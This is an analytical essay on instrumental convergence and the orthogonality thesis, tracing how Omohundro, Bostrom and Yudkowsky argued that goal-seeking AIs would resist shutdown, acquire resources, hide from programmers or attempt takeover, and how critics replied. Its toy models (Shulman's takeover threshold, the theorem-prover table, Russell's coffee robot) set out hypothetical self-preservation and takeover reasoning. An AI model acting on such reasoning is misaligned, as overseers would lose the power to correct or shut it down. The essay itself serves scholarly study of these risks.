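Anything a machine does, including computation, uses some combination of space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do work. Having more of these resources helps an agent achieve almost any goal, and it can ignore any it doesn't need. Omohundro therefore infers that agents with very different goals will all try to get more. The chess robot could use extra computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If it plans far enough ahead, it also has a reason to build a spaceship, since most resources are beyond Earth.

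On this argument, the robot has no reason to prefer honest ways of getting resources. Trade might be the most efficient method in one case and theft in another, and the robot chooses between them only by their effect on its chess. Omohundro compares its behaviour to that of a "human sociopath", although the robot has neither a personality disorder nor any concern for itself.

Omohundro suggests that designers could give systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, but he thinks the pressure to acquire more would remain. It would clearly remain for Yudkowsky's proof-seeking machine, which could always gain a little more certainty. A goal that didn't reward extra certainty would remove that reason to acquire more, so designers would need to limit the reward for certainty as well as the amount the machine produces.

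Agents can also get more from the resources they already have. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" says that an extra unit of a resource should be equally useful wherever an agent might spend it. Suppose a system divides *S* units of memory between two programs and gives *s* of them to the first. It wants to minimise the total running time, *T*₁(*s*) + *T*₂(*S* − *s*). When both programs get some memory and more memory brings diminishing returns, the best division is the one where

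*T*₁′(*s*) = *T*₂′(*S* − *s*)

The symbols *T*₁′ and *T*₂′ stand for the change in each program's running time per extra unit of memory. If gaining a unit would speed up the first program by three seconds and losing one would slow the second by one second, moving a unit from the second to the first saves two seconds in total. Omohundro applies the same principle to the sizes of the heart and lungs, and to a machine's choice of which memories to keep. The machine should remember in detail what it learned from meeting a tiger, for example, but can forget an experience that will never help it make a decision.

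This drive seems mostly harmless, and Omohundro considers some of the others attractive. In 2007 he included a drive towards creativity, or searching for new ways to increase utility, and suggested that it could lead to behaviour like music, love and poetry. He explains this in much less detail than why a chess robot would steal.

### What would counteract the drives

Omohundro said in a 2007 talk that a system need not follow these drives if its top-level goals contradict them, but that it would be economically worse off for not doing so. A chess robot that also valued people's property might decline to steal a faster computer and win fewer games as a result.

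Omohundro therefore wants designers to include human values from the start, such as compassion and respect for human rights. By 2013 he was also calling for laws and enforcement, arguing that human societies usually keep even sociopaths from doing harm. His practical conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's in 2001, since both rely on good final goals to prevent harm.

### Early objections

Audiences often disliked the argument. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls people standing up, red in the face, and screaming that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was anthropomorphising machines or that his argument applied only to evolved systems. He replied with a shorter version, which he says his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following. If a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess when it is off, then it should try to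 stay on.

The short version is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism because it doesn't mention fear, ambition or any other human motive. Omohundro thinks the argument also covers companies, insect hives and bacteria. He sets aside "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, which he considers irrelevant to most real systems. But the argument is conditional, and the more serious critics doubted that real agents meet the condition.

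Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine Omohundro's argument as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In *AI prediction case study 5*, a post based on the paper, they separate a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could develop the drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain, because each step from a chess program to a power-seeking machine makes the machine better at its original goal. They say the strong claim needs further assumptions.

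They offer people as possible counterexamples, since many turn down high-powered careers, and some avoid becoming more rational or give up mental ability for other pleasures. If an AI could have any motive that a person can have, some AIs would presumably care as little about power as these people do. One commenter on the post objected that rationality is only an instrumental goal, so a person whose final goal is pleasure should trade some rationality for it. The objection is fair, but it also implies that the drives can be weak in agents with many competing goals, such as most people.

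The critique of the theorem is more damaging. The theorem shows that an irrational agent can lose resources, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that the agent may lose very little in practice. People buy extended warranties they don't need, yet they rarely let anyone drain their bank accounts by repeating the same trick. An AI with similarly modest losses would have little reason to redesign itself. It might also have a good reason not to, since a strict maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function omits. An AI that didn't fully understand its own values could fear leaving some out of the function and losing them for good.

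Armstrong and colleagues also note that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function if the function can be complicated enough. Calling an agent a maximiser therefore predicts little unless we know roughly what it maximises. Omohundro's predictions follow only if the function is fairly simple, or at least leaves out most of what people care about. Armstrong and colleagues find that assumption reasonable for many AI goals. They compare the model to supply and demand curves, which are useful to economists even though real buyers and sellers are more complicated.

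Omohundro was already trying to make the model more realistic in a 2012 book chapter, announced on his website, Self-Aware Systems. He argued that the drives apply almost as strongly to systems with too little computing power to be fully rational. He pointed out that even insects that respond to stimuli in fixed ways avoid predators expertly. This shows that self-protection doesn't require sophisticated reasoning. But insects got those responses from natural selection, so the example doesn't show that an equally simple machine would acquire them without either selection or a designer.

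Other critics deny that AI systems are goal-seekers of the kind Omohundro describes. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined. That space contains chess positions, not actions such as stealing a computer. More computing power would let the program search further through those positions, but it wouldn't lead the program to search outside them. The post adds that if someone taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised when it killed an opponent.

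This is correct about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro invited the criticism by telling the 2008 conference that his conclusions covered all the systems discussed there. But his definition is narrower. It requires a system to choose among actions in the world by predicting their effects on its goal, which a standard chess program doesn't do. A general-purpose system that could operate other computers might well do this if asked to play chess, and such a system is closer to the drone than to the chess program. The objection therefore limits the argument to systems with a broad enough view of the world and enough ways to act on it.

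### When the drives would lead to catastrophe

An AI that has Omohundro's drives and whose goals give no weight to people might still not attack anyone, because an attack could fail. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that could plausibly threaten humanity but couldn't be confident of winning. He argues that a lower chance of success makes a catastrophe less likely both because an attack would fail more often and because the AI would have less reason to attempt one.

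An AI in this position has to compare the value of cooperation, *C*, with the values of a successful attack, *V*, and a failed one, *F*. If its chance of success is *p* and success is worth more to it than failure, it does better to attack when

*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*)

Suppose an AI could get 10 units of what it values by cooperating, 1,000 by taking over, and nothing if it tried to take over and failed. It should then try to take over if its chance of success is above 1%, so it would be dangerous even when it was quite likely to fail.

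Shulman suggests two ways to reduce the risk if nobody can build a reliably safe AI. One is to build systems whose demand for resources people can easily satisfy. If the AI in the example had no use for more than 12 units, a takeover would be worth 12 to it and cooperation still 10, so it would need a chance of success above 83% to prefer a takeover. The other is for people to credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it could get from a successful attack. If they promised the original AI 500 units and it believed them, the chance of success it would need would rise from 1% to 50%.

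Both measures become less useful as the AI's chance of success approaches certainty. A promise also works only if the AI believes people will keep it after the AI has given up whatever made it a threat, when they might be tempted to break it. Omohundro had proposed a speculative protection for the weaker side of such a bargain, called "energy encryption". The weaker side would scramble its stored energy so that no one else could use it, and a conqueror would then gain nothing by seizing the energy and would do better to trade.

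The formula also applies to the chess robot facing permanent shutdown. Cooperation and failure are both worth zero to it, so the threshold is zero and any chance of success makes resistance worthwhile. A policy of destroying every AI suspected of disloyalty would put those AIs in the same position. Pausing suspect systems and sometimes restarting them would instead give them something to lose by resisting.

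## How Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to hold both claims

Five years before *The Basic AI Drives*, Bostrom described a machine that has no human motives but would still fight to protect its goal. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagines a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It "would resist with all its might" any attempt to change this goal. He mentions it in passing to show that AIs need not share human motives, alongside a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and has no desire to free itself. Later in the paper, he describes well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a goal system, producing a machine that turns the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

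Bostrom gives a general argument for only one convergent goal, goal preservation. He argues that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now, a point Omohundro later made with his chess robot. In 2003 Bostrom treated this mainly as good news. He says a true friend wants to go on caring about you, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly won't deliberately stop being friendly. Yudkowsky had wanted designers to avoid goal preservation because programmers make moral mistakes. Bostrom cites *Creating Friendly AI* on friendliness but draws nearly the opposite lesson, that designers should give an AI an explicit top goal because the AI will keep it.

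Bostrom was also fairly relaxed about getting that goal right. He thought designers wouldn't need to define it in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to work out what they would have wanted after thinking for a very long time. But this only works if the machine's goal is already to help, and a paperclip maker would defend its goal as firmly as a friendly machine would.

### Aliens, cheesecakes and atoms

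Yudkowsky developed both claims at greater length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky had a draft of the chapter two years earlier.

In that draft, Yudkowsky (2006) uses evolution to explain why people read human motives into machines. If an adaptation needed ten genes, each carried by only half the population, on average one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so selection would rarely favour the complete machinery. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly every member of the species shares its parts. As a result, people have much the same emotions as one another and can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place. They do this without noticing, and it works badly for anything that isn't human. He cites an experiment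 by Barrett and Keil in which people read stories about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, yet still tended to picture it as having human limitations.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration comes from the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. If challenged, the artist might reply that the aliens would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin. The artist would be starting from a human preference and looking for a neutral-sounding reason for aliens to adopt it, much as people on the mailing lists had done when they told Yudkowsky that an AI would give itself a human instinct because it was useful.

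Yudkowsky also objects to arguments that infer what an AI will do from what it could do. In his example, a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect giant cheesecakes unless it also has a motive to bake them. He raises this objection against both optimists who expect an AI to cure diseases and pessimists who expect it to wipe out humanity.

Later in the chapter, he describes an unFriendly AI with nanotechnology. It can rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals, so it doesn't need robot armies or blackmail. It neither hates people nor loves them, he writes, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He had made the same point much less memorably in 2001, when he wrote about computronium.

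Yudkowsky tells readers not to generalise about what "AIs" will want, because two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. This seems to conflict with the sentence about atoms in the same chapter, which covers almost any powerful AI whose goals leave people out. He compares predicting an AI to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger can't foresee the turns but knows where the car will end up. That comparison works only if the destination is known, and with a failed Friendly AI it wouldn't be. One could still predict something like a stop for petrol, since a driver on a long journey will need fuel wherever she is going. The remark about atoms is a prediction of this kind, so it doesn't require the AI to want anything human.

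### The dispute over "universal instrumental values"

In 2008 Roko Mijic, who often commented on Yudkowsky's posts, argued that if so many agents would want the same instrumental goals, those goals are worth having in themselves. He called them "universal instrumental values" and proposed adopting them as final goals. Part of the appeal is that they don't seem to depend on the tastes of any one species.

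Yudkowsky replied on 22 August 2008 in *Invisible Frameworks*. Driving is useful for getting to many places, but someone who drove as an end in itself would just drive around without a destination. His main point was that people deciding whether to change their values have to use the values they already hold. Someone who adopts a goal because nearly every agent would find it useful must already think that wide usefulness is a good reason to value something for its own sake. Most of those agents wouldn't agree. A paperclip maker, for example, collects energy only to make paperclips, so it would have no reason to collect energy it would never use for that.

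A later commenter on LessWrong made a better case for Mijic's side, arguing that most of people's final goals, such as food, sex and social status, began as means to reproduction, so it isn't strange to turn a means into an end. That is true, but it explains where human values came from and gives no reason to repeat the process. Natural selection also turned only some means into ends, and people ended up caring about their children and friends as well as power.

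Another commenter asked whether Mijic's values were simply Omohundro's drives under a different name. The lists overlap, but Omohundro was predicting what agents would do in pursuit of other goals, and he wanted designers to add human values to restrain them. Mijic was recommending the same behaviour as the system's purpose. An AI with survival and resources among its final goals would be selfish in the 2001 sense, and by design. Several readers objected that Mijic had described an Unfriendly AI.

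The commenters also argued about which goals belonged on the list. Someone suggested destroying all other agents, because rivals can get in the way of almost any goal. Someone else replied that such a war would take enormous resources, and that animals usually have better things to do than fight every other member of their species. So an instrumental goal can look universal only because nobody has considered what it would take to pursue it. Bostrom pays much more attention to this in his version of the convergence claim.

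### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the two claims the names and definitions that most later writers use. Bostrom starts by arguing against anthropomorphism and quotes Yudkowsky's passage about the bug-eyed monster at length. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but he argues that their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom turns to self-preservation only after this, so his argument for it can't depend on machines resembling people.

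The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can be high or low on one axis whatever its position on the other. Bostrom says "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself.

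Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. This narrow meaning lets him avoid several arguments in philosophy. David Hume held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, which would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs could motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

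He deals similarly with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, and he may have been right, but the man could still be very good at planning. Similarly, there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but an AI could lack that kind of understanding and still be very good at achieving its goals.

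Bostrom's definition of intelligence makes the orthogonality thesis easier to defend. It also suits his purpose, since a machine that plans well is dangerous whether or not a philosopher would call it rational. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular final goal would be easy in practice. The thesis also doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to end up with a strange goal, because that would depend on how people build it.

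Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do, even though the orthogonality thesis might seem to make it unpredictable. If its designers were competent, it will pursue the goal they chose. If they made it by copying a human brain in detail, it might inherit that person's motives, although the copying could corrupt them. The third way doesn't require knowing its final goal. It relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

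### Five convergent goals and their limits

Bostrom lists five categories of convergent instrumental goals. The first is self-preservation, for which he gives the same reason Yudkowsky and Omohundro had already given. He claims only that agents that do not value survival for its own sake would still care about it "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions".

Bostrom calls goal preservation "goal-content integrity" and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival, since a program that can copy itself need not care about any particular copy. But an agent might deliberately change its goals. It could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might respond to what other agents want its goals to be, or it might already have the goal of becoming more compassionate. It might also change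 its goals to save storage space, a case Bostrom takes from Omohundro. Bostrom compares some of these changes to the decision to have a child, since people who don't especially like children sometimes become parents expecting to love the child for its own sake.

The third category is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and more information tend to lead to better decisions. Bostrom disagrees with part of Omohundro's argument here. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or has a policy of not betting, loses very little by having inconsistent probabilities and saves the effort of correcting them. It may not need much intelligence of its own if it can get reliable advice. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it settles on a rock and then digests part of its own brain. He expects the incentive for cognitive enhancement to be very strong in the special case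 of an agent with fairly unbounded goals that could become the first superintelligence and so gain control of the future.

Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn what an agent has into what it values. Whether a new technology is an improvement depends on who is judging it. Mechanised looms made weaving more efficient, but the Luddite weavers had good reason to oppose them because they would make the weavers' skills worthless. Bostrom expects the pursuit of better technology to be clearest in what he calls a superintelligent singleton, a superintelligence with no serious rivals or opposition. Even a singleton might not develop a technology if doing so would take too many resources, if one of its final values ruled it out, or if the technology could become dangerous were the singleton to break apart later.

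The last category, resource acquisition, threatens people most directly. A singleton could build self-reproducing spacecraft, and after building the first successful one it could gradually colonise much of the observable universe. Because expansion would take so little further effort, even resources of little value could justify it. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use material from other stars to defend the planet, or to run computers that worked out better ways to arrange it.

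A modest goal might not limit how many resources a machine gathers either. Suppose a machine wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking its work and, like Yudkowsky's proof-seeking machine, gain a little more certainty each time. Bostrom points out that if checking uses up nothing the machine cares about, and nothing else it could do would serve its goal better, it will keep checking and keep gathering resources to check with. This also weakens the exception Yudkowsky made in 2001 for once-off goals, because a machine that wanted to have rung a bell could spend the rest of time making sure that it had. But it matters a good deal whether the machine cares about the resources it uses. If each tonne of matter it used counted against its goal as much as losing a hundredth of a percentage point of certainty, it would stop once another tonne of checking equipment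 would add less certainty than that.

Bostrom argues that even an impatient machine, which places little value now on resources it will gain far in the future, can have a reason to keep expanding, because it also discounts the resources it will spend then. Suppose a machine values things in the distant future at 1% of their value today. A probe that will use 5 units of resources then and bring in 8 represents a loss of 0.05 and a gain of 0.08 in today's terms, so the machine still has a reason to plan on sending it.

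The argument for unlimited expansion is much stronger for a singleton, a machine that nobody can resist, than for an AI competing with others of similar ability. Bostrom says that agents without easy ways to gather resources may find it not worth the effort, and that a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything. He admits that nobody fully understands how the argument applies among several superintelligences, or to one that suspects another exists. He adds that a superintelligence that thinks it may be living in someone else's simulation could have quite different instrumental reasons. Anyone who applies the argument to weaker systems therefore needs further arguments.

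Bostrom credits Omohundro with two "pioneering papers" on the subject and says the underlying idea is the same as his own, but he avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have a good instrumental reason to file a tax return, and nobody says they have a drive to do it.

In his conclusion, Bostrom combines the two theses in the example of a machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might behave well for years because cooperating with people got it more computers. If it could later get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had not changed. This is a problem for anyone who plans to judge an AI by its conduct while it is still weak. Yudkowsky made a similar remark in 2001, that a young AI might have reasons to hide from its programmers.

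Yudkowsky later adopted Bostrom's terms. In an exchange that the economist Caplan (2016) quotes, Yudkowsky lists the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence and asks which of them Caplan denies. Caplan agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice" and complains that the rest of Yudkowsky's orthogonality statement is jargon. Yudkowsky's version of orthogonality is stronger than Bostrom's because it includes the claim that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that nobody can truly judge something to be right without being motivated to do it. Bostrom had deliberately left that question open, so a reader who accepts moral internalism could reject Yudkowsky's version and still accept Bostrom's.

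Yudkowsky's recent work still combines the two claims. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, describes an AI that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect of pursuing its own ends, or as a step towards those ends. It rejects the idea of an AI that hates people.

### What moved the emphasis

The convergence argument changed little between 2001 and 2012, but Yudkowsky became much less confident that designers would give an AI the right final goals. In 2001 he thought that only extreme stupidity could lead anyone to make solving the Riemann Hypothesis an AI's final goal. In the 2006 draft, his example of a dangerous mistake was a published proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard, who had suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned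 as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with such values might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

Yudkowsky illustrates how this could go wrong unnoticed with a story about the US Army that he warns may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It correctly sorted another 100 photographs they had held back, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. An AI could likewise pass every test while it was weak, then fail when it became powerful enough to create situations its makers had never tested. Hibbard objected that the comparison doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, and he had already replaced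 his 2001 proposal with another design.

In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard that any number of AI researchers had made similar mistakes and that the chapter singled him out because he had published his. In the chapter, Yudkowsky allows that Friendly AI might be beyond human ability, but considers it more likely that the problem is solvable and that nobody will solve it in time. Bostrom also became more pessimistic. In 2003 he recommended building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. By 2012 he thought it would probably be easier to build one that valued only the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare.

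Yudkowsky says that as a young man he thought a superintelligence would discover whatever was truly valuable, and that if nothing was, building one could do no harm that mattered. This amounts to denying the orthogonality thesis, since it assumes that enough intelligence leads to the right goals. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that by 2000 he was working on how to give an AI a morality. He also recalls that in 2001 he hadn't yet admitted that his earlier view was wrong in any important way, and that he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless.

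Yudkowsky dates the real change in his thinking to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that an "insight into optimization" let him see what his 1997 proposals would have done. Until then he had accepted in theory that a Friendly AI project could fail but hadn't felt that it could happen, much as a teenager who skips the seat belt doesn't really believe in car accidents. Afterwards he thought he had to stop and admit that he wasn't ready to write code. He also recalls trying to explain to other researchers how small the target was within the space of possible designs.

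Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, in a series of posts about learning to think clearly, so it may be tidier than what happened. But an earlier mailing-list message, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, gives it some support. There, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences).

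Readers of the 2008 post disagreed with his new strategy. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a cautious project was unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building powerful AI sooner without knowing that the result would be good.

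It is fairly safe to infer that the events of 2002 made Yudkowsky put more weight on convergent goals, though he doesn't say so. In 2001, his reply to the danger of convergence had depended on the AI having good final goals. If designers have a 95% chance of getting those goals right, for example, the convergence argument describes what happens in one case out of twenty, but if their chance is only 5%, it describes nineteen out of twenty. Someone who moved from the first estimate to the second would naturally talk less about how an AI lacks human selfishness and more about what it would do even without it.

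There is no good evidence that Omohundro caused the change. Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to 2002, five years before Omohundro presented his first paper on the subject. Yudkowsky's chapter was circulating by June 2006, and the draft from that August has the sentence about atoms. Yudkowsky thanks thirteen people in the draft for their comments, including Bostrom and Hibbard but not Omohundro. He doesn't mention Omohundro in his account of 2002 either. Omohundro is also missing from the reference list of Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), but this is weak evidence because the piece reuses the text of the older chapter. In a commentary printed with it, the philosopher Colin Allen complained that it cited nothing more recent than 2004.

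Yudkowsky and Bostrom had chances to influence each other through Yudkowsky's institute. Omohundro may have affected how Yudkowsky presented the argument after 2007.

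## Whether the two claims contradict each other

Yudkowsky and Bostrom could hold both views without inconsistency because the views are about different things:

- Claim (a): An AI will not value itself as a final goal unless something puts that value there.
- Claim (b): Many final goals would give an AI instrumental reasons to protect itself.

The "something" in (a) could be a designer, competition among varying copies, or any other process that shapes an AI's goals. Claim (a) is about which final goals an AI has, while (b) is about what an AI will conclude it should do given those goals.

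The two claims do not contradict each other, because one machine can fit both. The chess robot described by Omohundro values nothing except chess, yet it resists shutdown. If (a) were false and every AI valued its own survival, (b) would be much less interesting, because people could predict that an AI would protect itself without an argument about chess.

The two claims contradict each other if someone strengthens either one. "No AI will protect itself unless someone builds in a survival instinct" is incompatible with (b), and "every intelligent machine ends up caring about itself" is incompatible with (a). People on both sides of the public debate have said things close to these.

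### Two theorem provers

Suppose an AI, the plain prover, has proving theorems as its only final goal and expects to produce 100 units of value if it keeps running. A second AI, the selfish prover, is identical except that it also assigns 50 units to its own survival. Each judges every outcome by its own final goals. Resistance is certain to work and doesn't itself reduce value. The table compares how much future value each AI would get by resisting and by complying.

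| What the engineers plan to do | Plain prover | Selfish prover |
|---|---|---|
| Shut it down, with no successor | 100 against 0: resists | 150 against 0: resists |
| Replace it with a successor that has the same goal and is worth 120 | 100 against 120: complies | 150 against 120: resists |
| Replace it with a successor that has another goal and is worth 10 | 100 against 10: resists | 150 against 10: resists |
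| Shut it down after its goal is permanently finished | 0 against 0: has no reason to resist | 50 against 0: resists |

The plain prover steps aside for a better successor, as Yudkowsky's machine would for the visitor from Aldebaran. It would accept any successor that shared its goal and was worth more than 100, while the selfish prover would accept only one worth more than 150. Once the goal is finished, the plain prover is indifferent between resisting and complying, so even a slight disadvantage to resisting would make it comply.

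These differences appear in the situations that should worry engineers least. People usually want to replace an AI urgently because its goal has turned out to be wrong, so they give the replacement a different goal. Both provers resist such a replacement, and both resist a permanent shutdown.

Even the plain prover could resist a routine upgrade if it had doubts about its successor. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the engineers have got the goal wrong, in which case the successor is worth only 10. The successor's expected value is then 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 10 = 98, which is less than 100, so the plain prover resists. The case in the last row of the table is also rarer than it looks, because a prover that is slightly unsure of its proof, or that could go on to prove another theorem, hasn't permanently finished.

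### What "it won't be selfish" suggests

The strongest argument that the two claims conflict rests on what people take them to mean. If a machine locks an engineer out of the server room, learning that it doesn't care about itself won't reassure her, because to her the plain prover and the selfish prover have done the same thing.

"It won't be selfish" sounds reassuring because an unselfish person usually gives way out of concern for somebody else. The plain prover has no concern for itself or anyone else, so it doesn't give way. Someone who tells a worried audience (a) but not (b) has said nothing false, but the audience may conclude that the machine will let people switch it off.

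That is a good reason never to offer (a) alone as reassurance, but it doesn't make the claims inconsistent. The distinction still matters to anyone trying to prevent the behaviour. Suppose the engineers can impose a 120-unit penalty on a prover for resisting. The plain prover now complies with a permanent shutdown, since resisting would leave it with 100 − 120 = −20. The selfish prover still resists, because resisting would leave it with 30. Engineers who mistook the selfish prover for the plain one would set the penalty too low.

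Chin, an engineer at Newcastle University's Singapore campus, draws a similar practical lesson in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). Chin argues that engineers would have to restrain something inside machines if they had an inner will to survive, but can change the incentives if self-protection follows from pursuing a task. These incentives are the goals engineers assign, the information and actions available to the machine, and how closely people supervise it. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the goal that makes the plain prover resist is also inside the machine. Still, Chin's approach gives engineers more places to intervene than a search for a survival instinct would.

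### From "no evolved drives" to "no danger"

Some critics of AI risk start from a claim like (a) and reach a conclusion that does conflict with (b). They argue that an AI has no evolved drives and therefore won't turn on people.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a strong version of this argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of attaining a goal, and says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed machine needn't have those goals. It could be more like the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker compares the fear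 of a robot takeover to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

Pinker adds, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, that even a machine that wanted to take over would need people to build its processors, power supply and robotic limbs. He also thinks that prophets of doom underestimate how far norms and institutions shape what people do with technology.

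Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador put more weight on biology in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They write that intelligence doesn't generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and reproduce, so people have come to equate it with the drive to dominate. LeCun and Zador argue that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

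LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. They conclude that dominance-seeking is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence.

None of these critics thinks AI is harmless. LeCun and Zador expect people to use it in weapons, and they cite a prediction that it could displace 47% of American jobs. But they claim that a machine won't try to take over on its own account.

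The argument succeeds against anyone who believes that intelligence brings a will to power. Yudkowsky had used much the same reasoning against people who attributed human instincts to machines. Pinker mentions the orthogonality thesis with approval in a 2020 Future of Life Institute conversation, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, although he calls it a "fancy-schmancy" term for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. He and the people he criticises therefore agree about most of (a).

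Some sceptics and many writers on AI safety agree that an AI need not think like a human, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. One sceptic blamed fears of AI on a false analogy with human nature. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists replied that writers on AI safety constantly warn against that analogy. Many of them are worried precisely because an AI's mind could be so different from ours.

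A critic who concludes that a machine without evolved drives won't try to resist or take over must also assume that only an evolved drive would make it do so. Claim (b) contradicts that assumption by describing another cause.

### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered Pinker and LeCun by name in 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he says a machine will pursue self-preservation as a subgoal of whatever objective engineers give it, whether or not they build in a desire for self-preservation. Death isn't bad in itself for a machine, he says, but "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

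Russell also writes there that the machine "is going to have those emotions anyway". Taken literally, that would contradict (a), because the plain prover has a reason to stay on but nothing in its design amounts to a fear of death. The rest of his article makes clear that he means subgoals, and his case is stronger without the word "emotions".

Russell gave a more exact version in a Facebook discussion with several other researchers, which began when LeCun posted the *Scientific American* article. A reader later reproduced the discussion as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell describes a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities, and some situations bring a reward. His agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch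 it off before it does so, and it has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the agent off first. The agent's expected value is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody has given the agent hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

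This settles the point about evolution, since the model includes no evolutionary history. It proves less about actual robots, because resistance usually has a downside. A 1% risk of being switched off wouldn't justify an action that reduced the coffee's value by 2%.

### The critics' answers

Zador objected on roughly these grounds. He argued that killing people is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent, because people will retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot, he said, would have countless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared killing people to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with *X* = 642 and *Y* = −638, which is correct but hardly the natural solution.

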